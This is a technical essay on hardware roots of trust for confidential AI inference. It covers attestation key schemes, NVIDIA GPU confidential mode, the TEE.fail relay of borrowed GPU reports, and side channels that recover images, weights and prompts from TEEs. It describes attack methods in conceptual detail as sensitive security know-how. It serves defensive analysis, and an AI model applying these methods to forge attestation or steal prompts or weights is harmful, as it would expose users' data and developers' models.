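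AMD's **Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key** (VLEK) ties a report directly to a cloud company. AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered company. To get a key for a particular machine, the company sends AMD the machine's chip identifier and firmware level, and AMD derives the key from the company's seed. Once the company installs the key, the machine signs reports with it instead of the key derived from the machine's own root secret. AMD's certificate for the key identifies the company.

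With AMD's VLEK, the relying party has to trust the cloud company to request keys only for machines in guarded buildings, but it doesn't need a separate list of chips, which should make verification simple. AMD intends VLEK for cloud companies, so a bank with its own servers probably can't use it.

The **Proof of Cloud Alliance** keeps a public registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. Several independent organisations manage it, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. The evidence can include a visit by members, cryptographic proofs of what a cloud company's website displayed, and radio tags that reveal tampering. A relying party looks up the chip in the registry and has to trust the majority of members, but no owner can vouch for its own machine's location alone. Sakurai considers the visits and votes too burdensome for an organisation that only wants to identify its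 own machines. That is fair, but a registry for parties who distrust one another needs a similar process.

### Adding a second chip's testimony

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses the server's trusted platform module (TPM) as a second root of trust. The cloud company certifies the TPM's permanent key to vouch that the TPM is in one of its data centres. The TPM, or a virtual one that the host provides, signs a list of the software it has recorded. The confidential virtual machine's report identifies the TPM's signing key and includes many of the measurements in the TPM's list. The relying party checks both signatures and compares the measurements.

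The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers at Google. AMD's reports currently cover only what the host loaded at launch, so they lack the later measurements the comparison needs.

The relying party must also trust the cloud company and the TPM's manufacturer. With a virtual TPM, part of the evidence also depends on the untrusted hypervisor. When a customer rents a whole server, the design also uses an Intel feature to measure the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues note that if the virtual TPM's link fails, the relying party still has the ordinary TEE guarantees. According to Sakurai, their paper reports that getting a signed list takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one. A half-second delay is tolerable when a developer releases a decryption key once, but not for a service that attests a new connection for every short request.

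### A stolen key against each mechanism

Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key from their own server and uses it to forge a report. Matching the chip identifier stops the forgery because the key's certificate contains the identifier of the attacker's chip, which no approved organisation has signed. The attacker can copy an approved machine's published certificate, but the identifier in it won't match the one for the attacker's chip.

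This argument depends on where the relying party gets the identifier. AMD's reports contain it, but a forger controls everything in a forged report. They could insert an approved chip's identifier and enclose AMD's certificate for their own chip. A verifier that checked only the signature and the identifier would accept the report. A verifier can catch the forgery by confirming that AMD issued the certificate for the identifier in the report. This attack is an inference from how the documents fit together, but Trail of Bits found the same kind of mistake in WhatsApp's service. The client read the firmware version from the report, where compromised firmware could falsify it, instead of from AMD's certificate.

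VLEK also stops this attacker if the relying party requires a VLEK from a named company, because the stolen key comes from the attacker's own chip, not from that company's seed. If the relying party accepts either type of key, VLEK makes no difference.

The TPM design is harder to judge. An attacker might rent an ordinary server in the approved cloud, obtain a genuine signed list from its TPM, and forge a TDX report that refers to that TPM. Rezabek and colleagues offer a proof that their design prevents attackers from combining evidence from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious. But a stolen attestation key gives an attacker more power than control of the host's software does, so the TPM's evidence may not be enough unless the relying party also checks the chip identifier. This is again an inference, not a demonstrated attack.

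The table applies the same test to a key stolen from an approved machine. The last two columns are inferences from the designs, except for the third-column entry on TEE Anchor, which is Sakurai's argument.

| Mechanism | Newly trusted party | Key from the attacker's own machine | Key from an approved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | Cloud company | Rejected, if the relying party requires a VLEK | Accepted |
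| Platform Ownership Endorsements | Owner | Rejected | Accepted |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Cloud company and TPM maker | Uncertain without an identifier check | Probably accepted |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Majority of members | Rejected | Accepted |
| TEE Anchor | Owner | Rejected | Accepted |

### Where matching identifiers fails

A technician and an administrator who attack one approved server together can extract its key and use it to forge reports elsewhere. Every forged report carries an approved identifier, and the server can keep working normally in its rack. Sakurai excludes this attacker from its threat model and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security.

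In most of these designs, a stolen key exposes one identifier, but AMD's VLEK may be worse. AMD derives VLEKs from a seed assigned to each cloud provider, and their certificates don't contain a chip identifier. If machines at the same firmware level share a key, as this suggests, an attacker who stole it could impersonate all of them, and the provider couldn't revoke one machine without replacing the key on the others.

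**Someone copied the key before delivery.** An attacker who has the server for an afternoon during shipping can extract its key and send the server on. The cloud company then inspects the machine, finds nothing wrong, puts it in a guarded hall and signs its identifier. Sakurai also leaves this case out, but suggests that the organisation reset the machine's attestation data on arrival, with a function such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. A reset replaces the keys on the machine but can't erase the attacker's copy. If the old certificate remains valid and the identifier stays the same, the copy would presumably still work. This may be why Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work.

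A firmware update, which replaces the attestation key, might help as well, unless the attacker had extracted the root secret.

An attacker who has the root secret of their own chip normally can't use it to claim another chip's identifier, because every key derived from that secret still belongs to the same chip. Matching identifiers fails if the attacker has the secrets of approved chips or the vendor's certificate-signing key. In both cases, the owner's signature is genuine, but the identifier on the vendor's side of the comparison is false.

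The same assumptions limit Sakurai's claim that TEE Anchor also mitigates relay attacks. The claim depends on a connection's private key leaking only through physical attacks, which an approved building prevents. Poor random numbers or one of the hypervisor attacks on AMD's processors could expose the key even inside an approved building.

### Revocation by the owner

TEE Anchor lets an organisation that signs identifiers withdraw its signatures by publishing a revocation list. The owner doesn't have to report a compromised machine to the chip vendor and wait for the vendor to act. Checking the list added less than a millisecond in Sakurai's tests.

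Owners also know things that vendors don't, such as when they have sold a server, lost one in transit or found an unexplained board in a memory slot. A sale is the most routine of these events and perhaps the easiest to overlook. If a company forgets to revoke the approved identifier of a server it has sold, the buyer can attack the machine at home while it is still approved.

Revocation still depends on someone noticing the theft and on relying parties downloading the current list. Relying parties also need a trustworthy source for the approved identifiers, which participants in the IETF's discussions have raised as a difficulty. A developer can get these identifiers under a contract with the cloud company. The user of an AI service often gets them from the company that runs the service, which may be the party the TEE is meant to protect them from. After Trail of Bits raised the question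 of which processors WhatsApp's users should trust, Meta began publishing its authorised host identities in an external log. Outsiders can now see which machines Meta has approved, but they still have to trust Meta about where those machines are.

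## How a GPU's trust depends on the processor beside it

In an AI service, a confidential virtual machine on the main processor receives the prompts and decrypts the weights, but a graphics processor (GPU) does most of the arithmetic. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory and firmware, and the main processor's memory encryption doesn't extend to it. A confidential virtual machine normally treats devices as untrusted and sends them only encrypted data, which works for disks and network cards because they only store or deliver it. A GPU, however, needs readable data to compute on. Even with an approved processor in a guarded building, the developer therefore needs a second root of trust, inside the GPU.

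NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode depends on a confidential virtual machine running on the CPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any, and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

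Some services leave the GPU outside the protected area. Chutes, which runs AI workloads in TEEs and so has a product to promote, warns that these services can still show a valid report for the processor. Whoever controls the host can read the weights from the unprotected GPU.

### From the fuses to a signed report

NVIDIA has published only outlines of its design. Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the details from patents, experiments on an H100 and the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU. In this design, the driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

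1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Two intermediate certificates link this one to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, its small internal controllers check one another's firmware in sequence. The first has fixed start-up code, and some boards carry a separate security chip that checks the same firmware again. Later firmware arrives with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it in an ordinary driver release, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.
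3. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for this key.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from it.
5. Verification software in the virtual machine checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then requests a signed report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares these with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
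6. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result of this check includes the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, and whether the report contains the random number the verifier sent. The verifier keeps its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

Step 3 resembles a remedy that Shen and Qin proposed for AMD's processors, since altered firmware gets a different attestation key. But the Device Identity Key never changes, so someone who extracted it could presumably certify attestation keys they made themselves until NVIDIA revoked that GPU's certificate.

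### What the GPU encrypts and what it only fences off

The processor and the GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for devices in a server. In Hopper's confidential mode, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data with a session key and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.

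This encryption is stronger than the kind that current servers use for main memory, which doesn't detect altered or replayed data. NVIDIA's engineers write in ACM Queue that the H100 uses AES-GCM, a mode that detects altered data. Gu and colleagues add that each channel has a counter that advances with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again. Encrypting the same data twice also produces different ciphertext. The weak point is the processor's end of the connection, because the driver keeps its session keys in the virtual machine's memory.

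The GPU holds weights, prompts and intermediate results unencrypted in its memory. The H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, probably destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes this attack from its threat model. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggested a similar memory arrangement for server processors.

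A firewall in the GPU blocks the host's software from accessing this data and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu's team tested the register protection by reading the whole 16-megabyte control area, four bytes at a time, as a hostile administrator might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of these registers do.

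Published descriptions disagree about which NVIDIA GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 does not but its successor generation, Blackwell, does, though the study had no Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing confidential workloads, attributes memory encryption to NVIDIA's confidential mode in general, which conflicts with the evidence from the H100. A developer worried about someone opening the GPU package should check with NVIDIA before relying on either statement.

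### Several GPUs and direct attachment

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so an eight-GPU server divides the model among its GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. At first, Hopper's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which lets one virtual machine use several. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who tapped the NVLink connections or the switches between them could therefore read data derived from users' prompts, although tapping such fast wiring is probably much harder than fitting a board into a memory slot.

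Blackwell closes this gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts both PCIe and NVLink traffic. Red Hat (2026) lists confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell, with NVIDIA's Rubin generation to follow.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also working to eliminate the staging buffer. TDISP, a standard for trusted device interfaces, governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device and later releases it. Trusted processor-side firmware authenticates the GPU through SPDM, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. The hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Once the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

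Direct attachment removes much of the software encryption, and with it the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something. It also adds the GPU to the virtual machine's trusted computing base. Under TDISP, a GPU running malicious firmware could read or alter any private memory the processor lets it access, whereas with a staging buffer it can read only what the virtual machine sends it.

Adoption has been slow. When Gu and colleagues last revised their study, NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

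### A borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without finding a flaw in NVIDIA's hardware. In TEE.fail, they extracted the Intel key that let them forge TDX reports. They used the forged reports to attack dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running packaged applications in TDX with few changes, and presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own.

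Two applications built on dstack passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, which contain runnable code, and the other was a front end for a language model. Even if users of the second application had checked both reports, the machine's operator could have read their prompts.

The GPU report was accurate, and a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode with approved firmware had signed it. But it was a mistake to conclude that this GPU was doing the user's work. That conclusion is normally reasonable because the processor's report shows that a known program is running in a confidential virtual machine. That program checks the GPU, sets up the encrypted session and sends the data only to that GPU. If the processor's report is forged, there may be no such program. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that confidential virtual machines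 are "used for the trust anchor" in NVIDIA's system.

A fresh random number from the user doesn't prevent the deception, because the attacker can forward it to the genuine GPU, which signs a new report containing it. A TEE does much the same in a relay attack on attested TLS. One GPU could presumably supply reports for many unprotected servers until somebody noticed the same device identity in several places.

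### Tying the two reports together

A relying party needs proof that the GPU is attached to the processor that signed the other report, and that the two share the session keys protecting the data. Checking both reports through a single service doesn't supply this proof. Intel says the processor and GPU have independent TEEs and offers to verify both together. Its service checks the TDX report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. According to Intel's documentation, the service collects "independent evidence" for each, and Intel's software can request evidence from a GPU server that is "local or remote". This flexibility is useful to customers, but a relying party might want to rule out a remote GPU.

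In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Xia and Yu (2026) propose a common format for such combined results in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This makes it easier for software to apply one policy to both chips. How far the result can be trusted still depends on how the service established that the chips belong together.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the virtual machine collects the GPU's attestation report and includes it in the user data field of the processor's TDX report. The processor's signature then covers both reports, which stops a hostile host from replacing the GPU report on its way to the relying party and shows which GPU the measured program examined.

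It would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the program in the virtual machine sets the user data field, and someone with a stolen attestation key can fill that field with anything, including a report from a borrowed GPU. The same system requires later attestation requests to come from the same internet address, which its designers say makes it significantly harder to move a workload elsewhere. But an operator who controls the network at that address can forward traffic through the address.

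Having the GPU check the processor would have the same problem. Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU verifies that it is communicating with a genuine confidential virtual machine. If NVIDIA added one, the GPU would have to rely on the processor's report, and a well-forged report would pass the GPU's check as easily as it passes a person's. TDISP has the same limit. It lets the processor reliably identify the GPU attached to it, but a forger can falsely claim that the processor did so.

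The remedy therefore has to start with the processor's identity. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues observed service operators, rather than NVIDIA, adopting location checks and lists of approved processors. The design by Rezabek and colleagues, which uses a server's TPM as a second source of evidence, also starts from the processor's side.

An owner could also sign a list that pairs each processor's identifier with the identities of the GPUs installed beside it. A report from a borrowed GPU would then fail even if the processor's report passed. The owner would have to update the list whenever a technician replaced a GPU. The list would not help if an attacker stole the approved processor's key, because the attacker could combine a forged report from that processor with a relayed report from a GPU listed beside it.

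Routine faults can weaken these checks. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* documents a problem in which GPU attestation may report a mismatched measurement even though nothing is known to be wrong. The recommended workaround includes fully stopping the virtual machine. A developer who sees such failures regularly may be tempted to let the software ignore them.

### What outsiders have been able to check

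Gu's team identified six paths data takes between the virtual machine and an H100, and looked for information a hostile host could read or change.

| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read the headers and change the queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
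| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when an error occurs |
| Shared memory management | Most of it is encrypted, but the channel that sets it up has unprotected pointers and completion signals |
| Erasing GPU memory | The commands are signed but readable, and the completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

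The host can interfere most through the first path. Each command sits in a queue in ordinary memory. The table that locates the queue begins with its own address, so an attacker can find the table by scanning memory for a page that does the same. The attacker might then make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue's pointers, but the encryption prevents them from writing their own commands.

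The erasure path matters because a cloud company gives the same GPU to one customer after another. The researchers found that an attacker could tamper with the signal the driver uses to confirm that an erasure is complete. They did not show that this tampering exposes one customer's data to the next. The GPU also wipes its memory when it resets.

None of these findings exposed model weights or prompts. The last row matters most to the developer, because CUDA carries the weights, the users' data and the programs that process them. The researchers could see which session keys CUDA fetched, and they intercepted its calls to the encryption library OpenSSL. Their observations are consistent with proper encryption, but they call their account of how CUDA protects the data "reasoned speculation" because they couldn't follow it through NVIDIA's closed code.

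The researchers met the same obstacle inside the GPU. According to an NVIDIA talk, one controller produces the attestation reports, but according to NVIDIA's patents, a different one does. The researchers could not determine which is right. Both controllers are inside the trusted area, so the answer makes little difference to a customer. The security features for several GPUs weren't available on the researchers' machine. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

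The security firm CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in cloud services and found that the main attestation procedures worked as expected. It also criticised "opaque firmware trust anchors that cannot be independently verified" and the concentration of trust in vendors. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs its firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the revocation service, so a customer has little else to check NVIDIA's statements against.

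Researchers have reported fewer serious failures in NVIDIA's root of trust than in AMD's, but, as with Intel, this is partly because outsiders have had little to examine.

The MOLE attack exploits inadequate firmware checks in Arm's Mali GPUs. As *FAARM* (2025) explains, an attacker who controls the operating system can load malicious firmware into the GPU's internal controller through the normal driver interface. That firmware can copy data out of protected memory or silently alter an AI model's output. *FAARM* proposes that more privileged software on the processor check the firmware's signature before it is loaded. NVIDIA's GPUs have a different design and already check signatures during start-up, so MOLE doesn't apply to them directly, but an attacker who got past those checks would have similar opportunities.

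### The rented AI server when one root fails

Suppose the developer's rented server has a sound GPU but an attacker has broken the processor's root of trust. If the attacker can forge the processor's report, the developer will send them the key to the weights, which they can decrypt without using a GPU. If the attacker instead turns on debugging in the real virtual machine, they can copy the weights as the program decrypts them, before the GPU's protection begins. They can also look for the session keys in the virtual machine's memory and use them to decrypt the PCIe traffic.

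A stolen attestation key does less damage to a session already running on an honest server, because the key doesn't give access to the virtual machine's memory or reveal the keys shared with the GPU. Those protections last until an attacker tricks the developer or a user into connecting to a different server.

Now suppose the processor is sound but the GPU's root of trust has failed. The developer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, and only that program receives the decryption key. But the program sends the weights and prompts to the GPU, where malicious firmware can read them or change the answers. An attacker who had extracted a Device Identity Key could also try to substitute a fake GPU, since the hypervisor controls which device the virtual machine connects to. The fake would pass the GPU check and receive everything meant for the real one.

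| On the rented server | Attacker controls the virtual machine, GPU sound | Attacker controls the GPU, processor sound |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the stored weights | Exposed | Protected |
| Weights in use | Exposed | Exposed |
| Prompts and answers | Exposed | Exposed |
| Data that never goes to the GPU | Exposed | Protected, with staging buffers |

If either root fails, the other can't protect the weights and prompts, because they pass through both chips in readable form. A sound processor still protects other data from a bad GPU, such as the private keys for users' connections, account details and any stored files that the model doesn't process. With direct attachment through TDISP, this protection would depend on how much of its private memory the virtual machine opens to the GPU.

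## What an AI service loses when the root fails

The five kinds of failure differ in how much an attacker takes from the rented AI server, how long the damage lasts, and whether anyone finds out. The table assumes the attacker exploits each failure fully.

| Failure | Prompts | Weights | Assurance that the promised model is running | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation fails on one machine | Exposed on that machine | Exposed | Intact if the attacker can only read memory | None from the report |
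| One machine signs false reports | Exposed on that machine | Open to the attacker's program | Lost on that machine | None from the report |
| Attacker steals one attestation key | Exposed for every user the attacker can divert | Open to the attacker's computer | Lost wherever relying parties accept the key | Slight, if one chip identifier turns up in two places |
| Attacker steals one root secret | The same | The same | The same, whatever firmware version relying parties require | The same |
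| Attacker steals a vendor's key | The same, for every service that trusts the vendor | The same, for every such developer | Lost for every chip under that key | Slight, if the vendor comes across a certificate it never issued |

The developer loses about as much from the smallest failure as from the largest. Every server that runs the model needs all of its weights (or, for a very large model, every small group of servers does), so compromising one server or group is enough to expose them all.

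Users are less exposed, since a compromised machine receives only the prompts that the service sends to it. If a service spreads its traffic evenly over 1,000 servers, an attacker who compromises one of them can read about a thousandth of the prompts. But an operator who controls the routing can send a particular user's prompts to the compromised machine.

When attestation no longer reliably identifies the model and the program running it, an operator can run a smaller, cheaper model than the one users pay for, or run the right model inside a program that stores every prompt. The answers may look normal in either case. Attestation also gives little warning of model theft, which a developer is more likely to discover through an unexplained circuit board, an employee who talks, or a copy of the model on sale.

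### What a repair restores

After a firmware fix, attestation reports can again show which program answers prompts, provided that relying parties require the new version and the attacker hasn't taken a secret that survives the update. Answers given before the fix remain in doubt. A hospital that used the service to sort patients' scans, for example, can't establish afterwards whether the approved model or a cheaper substitute sorted them.

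Repairing the root of trust doesn't protect prompts or weights that an attacker has already copied. The weights are the more lasting loss because the developer can't invalidate them as it could a stolen password. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. If the developer trains a better model, the stolen one loses commercial value but remains just as capable.

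### Stealing images through repeated ciphertexts

Isolation can also fail partially, so that the attacker sees ciphertext but can't decrypt it. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues) tests whether seeing the ciphertext is enough to recover the images that users send to a neural network inside a TEE.

The attacker controls the host and records, for each address in the protected memory, whether the ciphertext changes when the program writes there. Under deterministic encryption, an unchanged ciphertext means that the program wrote the value that was already there. Neural networks do this often because of a common step called ReLU:

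ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Programs usually fill the memory for results with zeros beforehand, so when ReLU produces a zero, the ciphertext stays the same. The host learns which of the network's intermediate results were zero.

This is far less information than an image contains, because one intermediate result typically summarises a whole patch of pixels and the host learns only a yes or no about it. The researchers therefore queried the network with their own images, recorded the patterns, and trained software to turn a pattern into a rough picture. Further software then filled in the missing detail based on what such images generally look like. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's structure or weights.

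The tests covered 13 networks and five collections of images and videos. For chest X-rays, a recovery counted as a success when the network gave the recovered image the same diagnosis as the original.

| Attacker's own X-rays | Network compiled into a stand-alone program | Network run in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients only | 78.1% | 68.8% |
| Seven of the 14 diseases | 90.1% | 77.1% |

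Because the software invents some of the detail, a recovered X-ray could be a plausible image with the right diagnosis rather than the patient's own. To check for this, the researchers compared each recovered image with 100 X-rays of the same class, including the original. When the software had only healthy patients' images to learn from, the original was the closest match 66.5% of the time for the compiled network and 55.4% for PyTorch, against 1% by chance. The recovered images therefore carry information about individual patients. Videos were harder to recover, with the same prediction in 43.4% and 33.9% of cases.

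### Stealing a working copy of the weights

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same leak to target a model's weights. Exact recovery was hopeless because the pattern reveals only part of the information and a few wrong weights can ruin a network, so the attack looked for any set of weights that does the same job.

The attack uses a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. The attacker trains many small networks on related tasks, records the ciphertext pattern each one produces, and trains the hypernetwork to turn a pattern into weights that perform the matching task. Training took seven and a half hours on one gaming graphics card, in 30 rounds of 15 minutes. The attacker then records the victim network's ciphertext pattern and feeds it to the hypernetwork. One run of the victim is enough if it makes a two-way decision, and a network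 that distinguishes *k* classes needs at least *k* runs. The attacker does not need to query the victim, and needs to know only its input type and the kind of task it performs.

The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights for 17 victim networks. They report that the copies were 77% to 97% accurate, compared with 90% to 98% for the original classifiers. On chest X-rays, the copies scored 83% to 89% and the originals 90% to 95%. A simple copy of ResNet, a widely used image network, fell below the overall range, scoring only 68% to 73% when it had to distinguish ten classes. A deeper copy reached 76% to 83%, and a vote among 21 simple copies reached 91% to 94%.

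Stolen copies also help with further attacks. The researchers used theirs to infer more accurately whether a particular record had been in the victim's training data. In the CIPHERSTEAL experiments, the attackers trained a network on stolen training images and used it to design inputs that fool the original network, which raised their success rate from zero to as much as 30%.

Both studies have limits that matter for the rented server. The most detailed recordings came from a program-tracing tool that imitated the attack, because the existing attack software didn't run with AMD's current firmware. The results held even when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from making such recordings, so the attacker would need an interposer. The victims were small by today's standards and ran on the main processor. An H100 keeps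 its intermediate results inside its own package, where the host can't watch for repeated ciphertexts.

Nobody has shown that a large language model's weights can leak this way. An attacker who can switch on debugging gets the exact weights, so they don't need an approximation.

### Prompts to language models

Prompts are easier to steal than weights. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) reconstructed users' prompts from Intel TDX virtual machines without decrypting any memory.

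The hypervisor can reconstruct a prompt by tracking the memory accesses of the tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbers before a language model processes it. The tokenizer looks up each word or fragment in a table, and the method for placing entries in that table is public. The hypervisor can temporarily block pages of the virtual machine's memory to see which pages the virtual machine tries to use, then probe the processor's caches to narrow the location down to 64 bytes. The sequence of lookups reveals the fragments. The GPU's protection doesn't help because the tokenizer runs on the main processor. The attack affects the three generations of Intel Xeon that the researchers tested.

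Intel excludes such side channels from its threat model, and the root of trust works correctly throughout, so a user who checked the report would find nothing wrong. The service can still defend against the attack. The researchers built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2, an open Meta model with a vocabulary of 128,000 fragments. The tokenizer uses memory in the same way for any text, and they report an acceptable slowdown. A monitor inside the virtual machine can also look for an unusual number of page faults, which gives the victim a chance to notice the attack while it happens.

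Other leaks come from methods that make models faster. Sparse inference skips parts of the calculation that would contribute little, and which parts it can skip depends on the text. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ciphertext patterns leak information about tokens during sparse inference, and *SparSEEty* (2026) describes token extraction from serving systems that use this method.

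*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that in many machine-learning frameworks, activation functions, the family of steps that includes ReLU, use memory addresses that depend on the data. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' assumption that a neural network uses the same addresses whatever its input, which would make it immune to ordinary cache attacks. The paper's attack recovers hidden weights from networks in a TEE, and does better than an earlier method that needed around 100 queries per weight. Even at one query per weight, though, recovering a language model's weights would take billions of queries.

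### One key for every machine

All validators on the Secret network share one master key, the consensus seed, from which the network derives its other keys. One machine's failure can therefore affect everyone on the network.

In 2022 the SGX.Fail researchers bought an inexpensive PC with a processor affected by ÆPIC Leak and joined Secret Network by following its standard setup instructions. Intel's attestation service still accepted such machines, so the PC's enclave received the seed, which the researchers extracted using the flaw. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) quotes one of them, Andrew Miller, as saying they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network". With it they could have read every private transaction since the network began.

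Joining the network took no expertise, but an attacker had to do it before Secret's developers closed registration on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Anyone with an encrypted copy of the seed on a vulnerable machine could extract it years later. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable, but this excludes machines that someone prepared and didn't register. Secret Network said that, to the best of its knowledge, no malicious actor had exploited the flaw, but SGX.Fail says nobody can know for certain.

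Secret Network couldn't change its seed at the time. It changed the seed in 2025 in response to WireTap, but a new seed doesn't protect the transactions already recorded on its public blockchain.

Similar networks have tried to limit the damage from one failure. Phala says that only a restricted group of "gatekeepers" holds its master key. Oasis says that its transaction keys change at fixed intervals, called epochs, and that its machines erase the old ones so a later break-in can't expose past transactions. But erasing a key doesn't help if an attacker copied it while it was in use.

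An AI service can protect prompts as Oasis does, with a new key for each conversation. It can't protect weights this way because, even if the developer encrypted them with a different key for every server, each server would decrypt them to the same numbers.

### How many machines may receive the weights

Suppose an attacker compromises each machine independently with probability *p*, and a valid report from any of *n* machines releases the key to the weights. The chance that the developer loses the weights is

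*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1% and there are 1,000 approved machines, the chance of loss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten, it is about 1%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a good estimate of *p*. The number of machines matters much less for prompts. If the service spreads its traffic evenly, the expected share of prompts on compromised machines is 0.1% in both cases.

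The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, but real ones often don't. If the 0.1% comes entirely from the chance that someone finds a flaw in the processor model, all the machines fail together or none does. The chance of loss is then 0.1% for ten machines or 1,000, so shortening the list doesn't reduce it. The developer also has no sound machines to fall back on if someone finds the flaw. BadFuse, which works on AMD's whole Milan generation, is closer to this case than to independent failure.

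Attackers also choose their targets. If each of the ten approved machines has a 0.1% risk, the chance of loss is about 1%. If one of them instead stands in a badly guarded building and has a 5% risk, the chance rises to almost 6%. Most of that risk comes from the one machine, so removing it reduces the risk more than improving the other nine would.

Time matters too. If 0.1% is the risk per year, ten machines kept in service for five years give a chance of about 5%.

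The worst policy is to accept any genuine chip, because the attacker can then use their own machine, for which *p* is close to 1, and the number of honest machines hardly matters.

A popular service can't run on ten servers, but a developer with several models could keep the most valuable one on a few well-guarded machines and run the smaller ones on many more.

### What protects users when the chip doesn't

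Several large AI companies have built or designed private inference services that use TEEs. Hornetz and colleagues warned companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for this purpose, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. sysdesign-wiki's *TEE-for-private-AI-inference* describes the general pattern, which combines a TEE whose software the user's device checks against a public log, a relay that hides who is asking, and short-lived keys. Some designs add physical inspection of the hardware. These measures differ in how much they depend on the root of trust.

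| Measure | What it does if the root works | What remains if the root fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of approved software | Stops the operator from running unpublished software unnoticed | Little, because a false report can name an approved program |
| Relay run by another company | Separates the user's internet address from the prompt | The same protection, unless the prompt itself identifies the user |
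| Short-lived keys | Protect past conversations from a later break-in | Past conversations stay safe if the machine had already erased the keys |
| Inspection of hardware | Makes tampering harder to hide | Some protection against interposers, none against software attacks |

None of the four measures keeps the weights secret once an attacker is inside. Only the relay works just as well when the chip's security fails, provided the relay company doesn't cooperate with the operator. It also makes it harder for an operator to pick out one person's requests and send them to a compromised machine.

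**Apple's Private Cloud Compute** runs on Apple chips. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a log, users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log, and outside researchers can examine the software in a virtual environment. Apple says its teams also inspect the hardware while an outside observer monitors the process. Of the designs, this one protects most thoroughly against a dishonest employee or a secret software change. But Apple designs the chip, writes the software and runs the service, so if somebody stole Apple's signing keys or a government forced Apple to use them, users' devices would accept whatever those keys signed. A relay run by another company would still hide users' IP addresses.

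**Google's Private AI Compute** also concentrates some trust in one company, because Google designs the AI chips and runs the service. If the root of trust in Google's hardware failed, users would depend on measures outside the chip, as Apple's users do.

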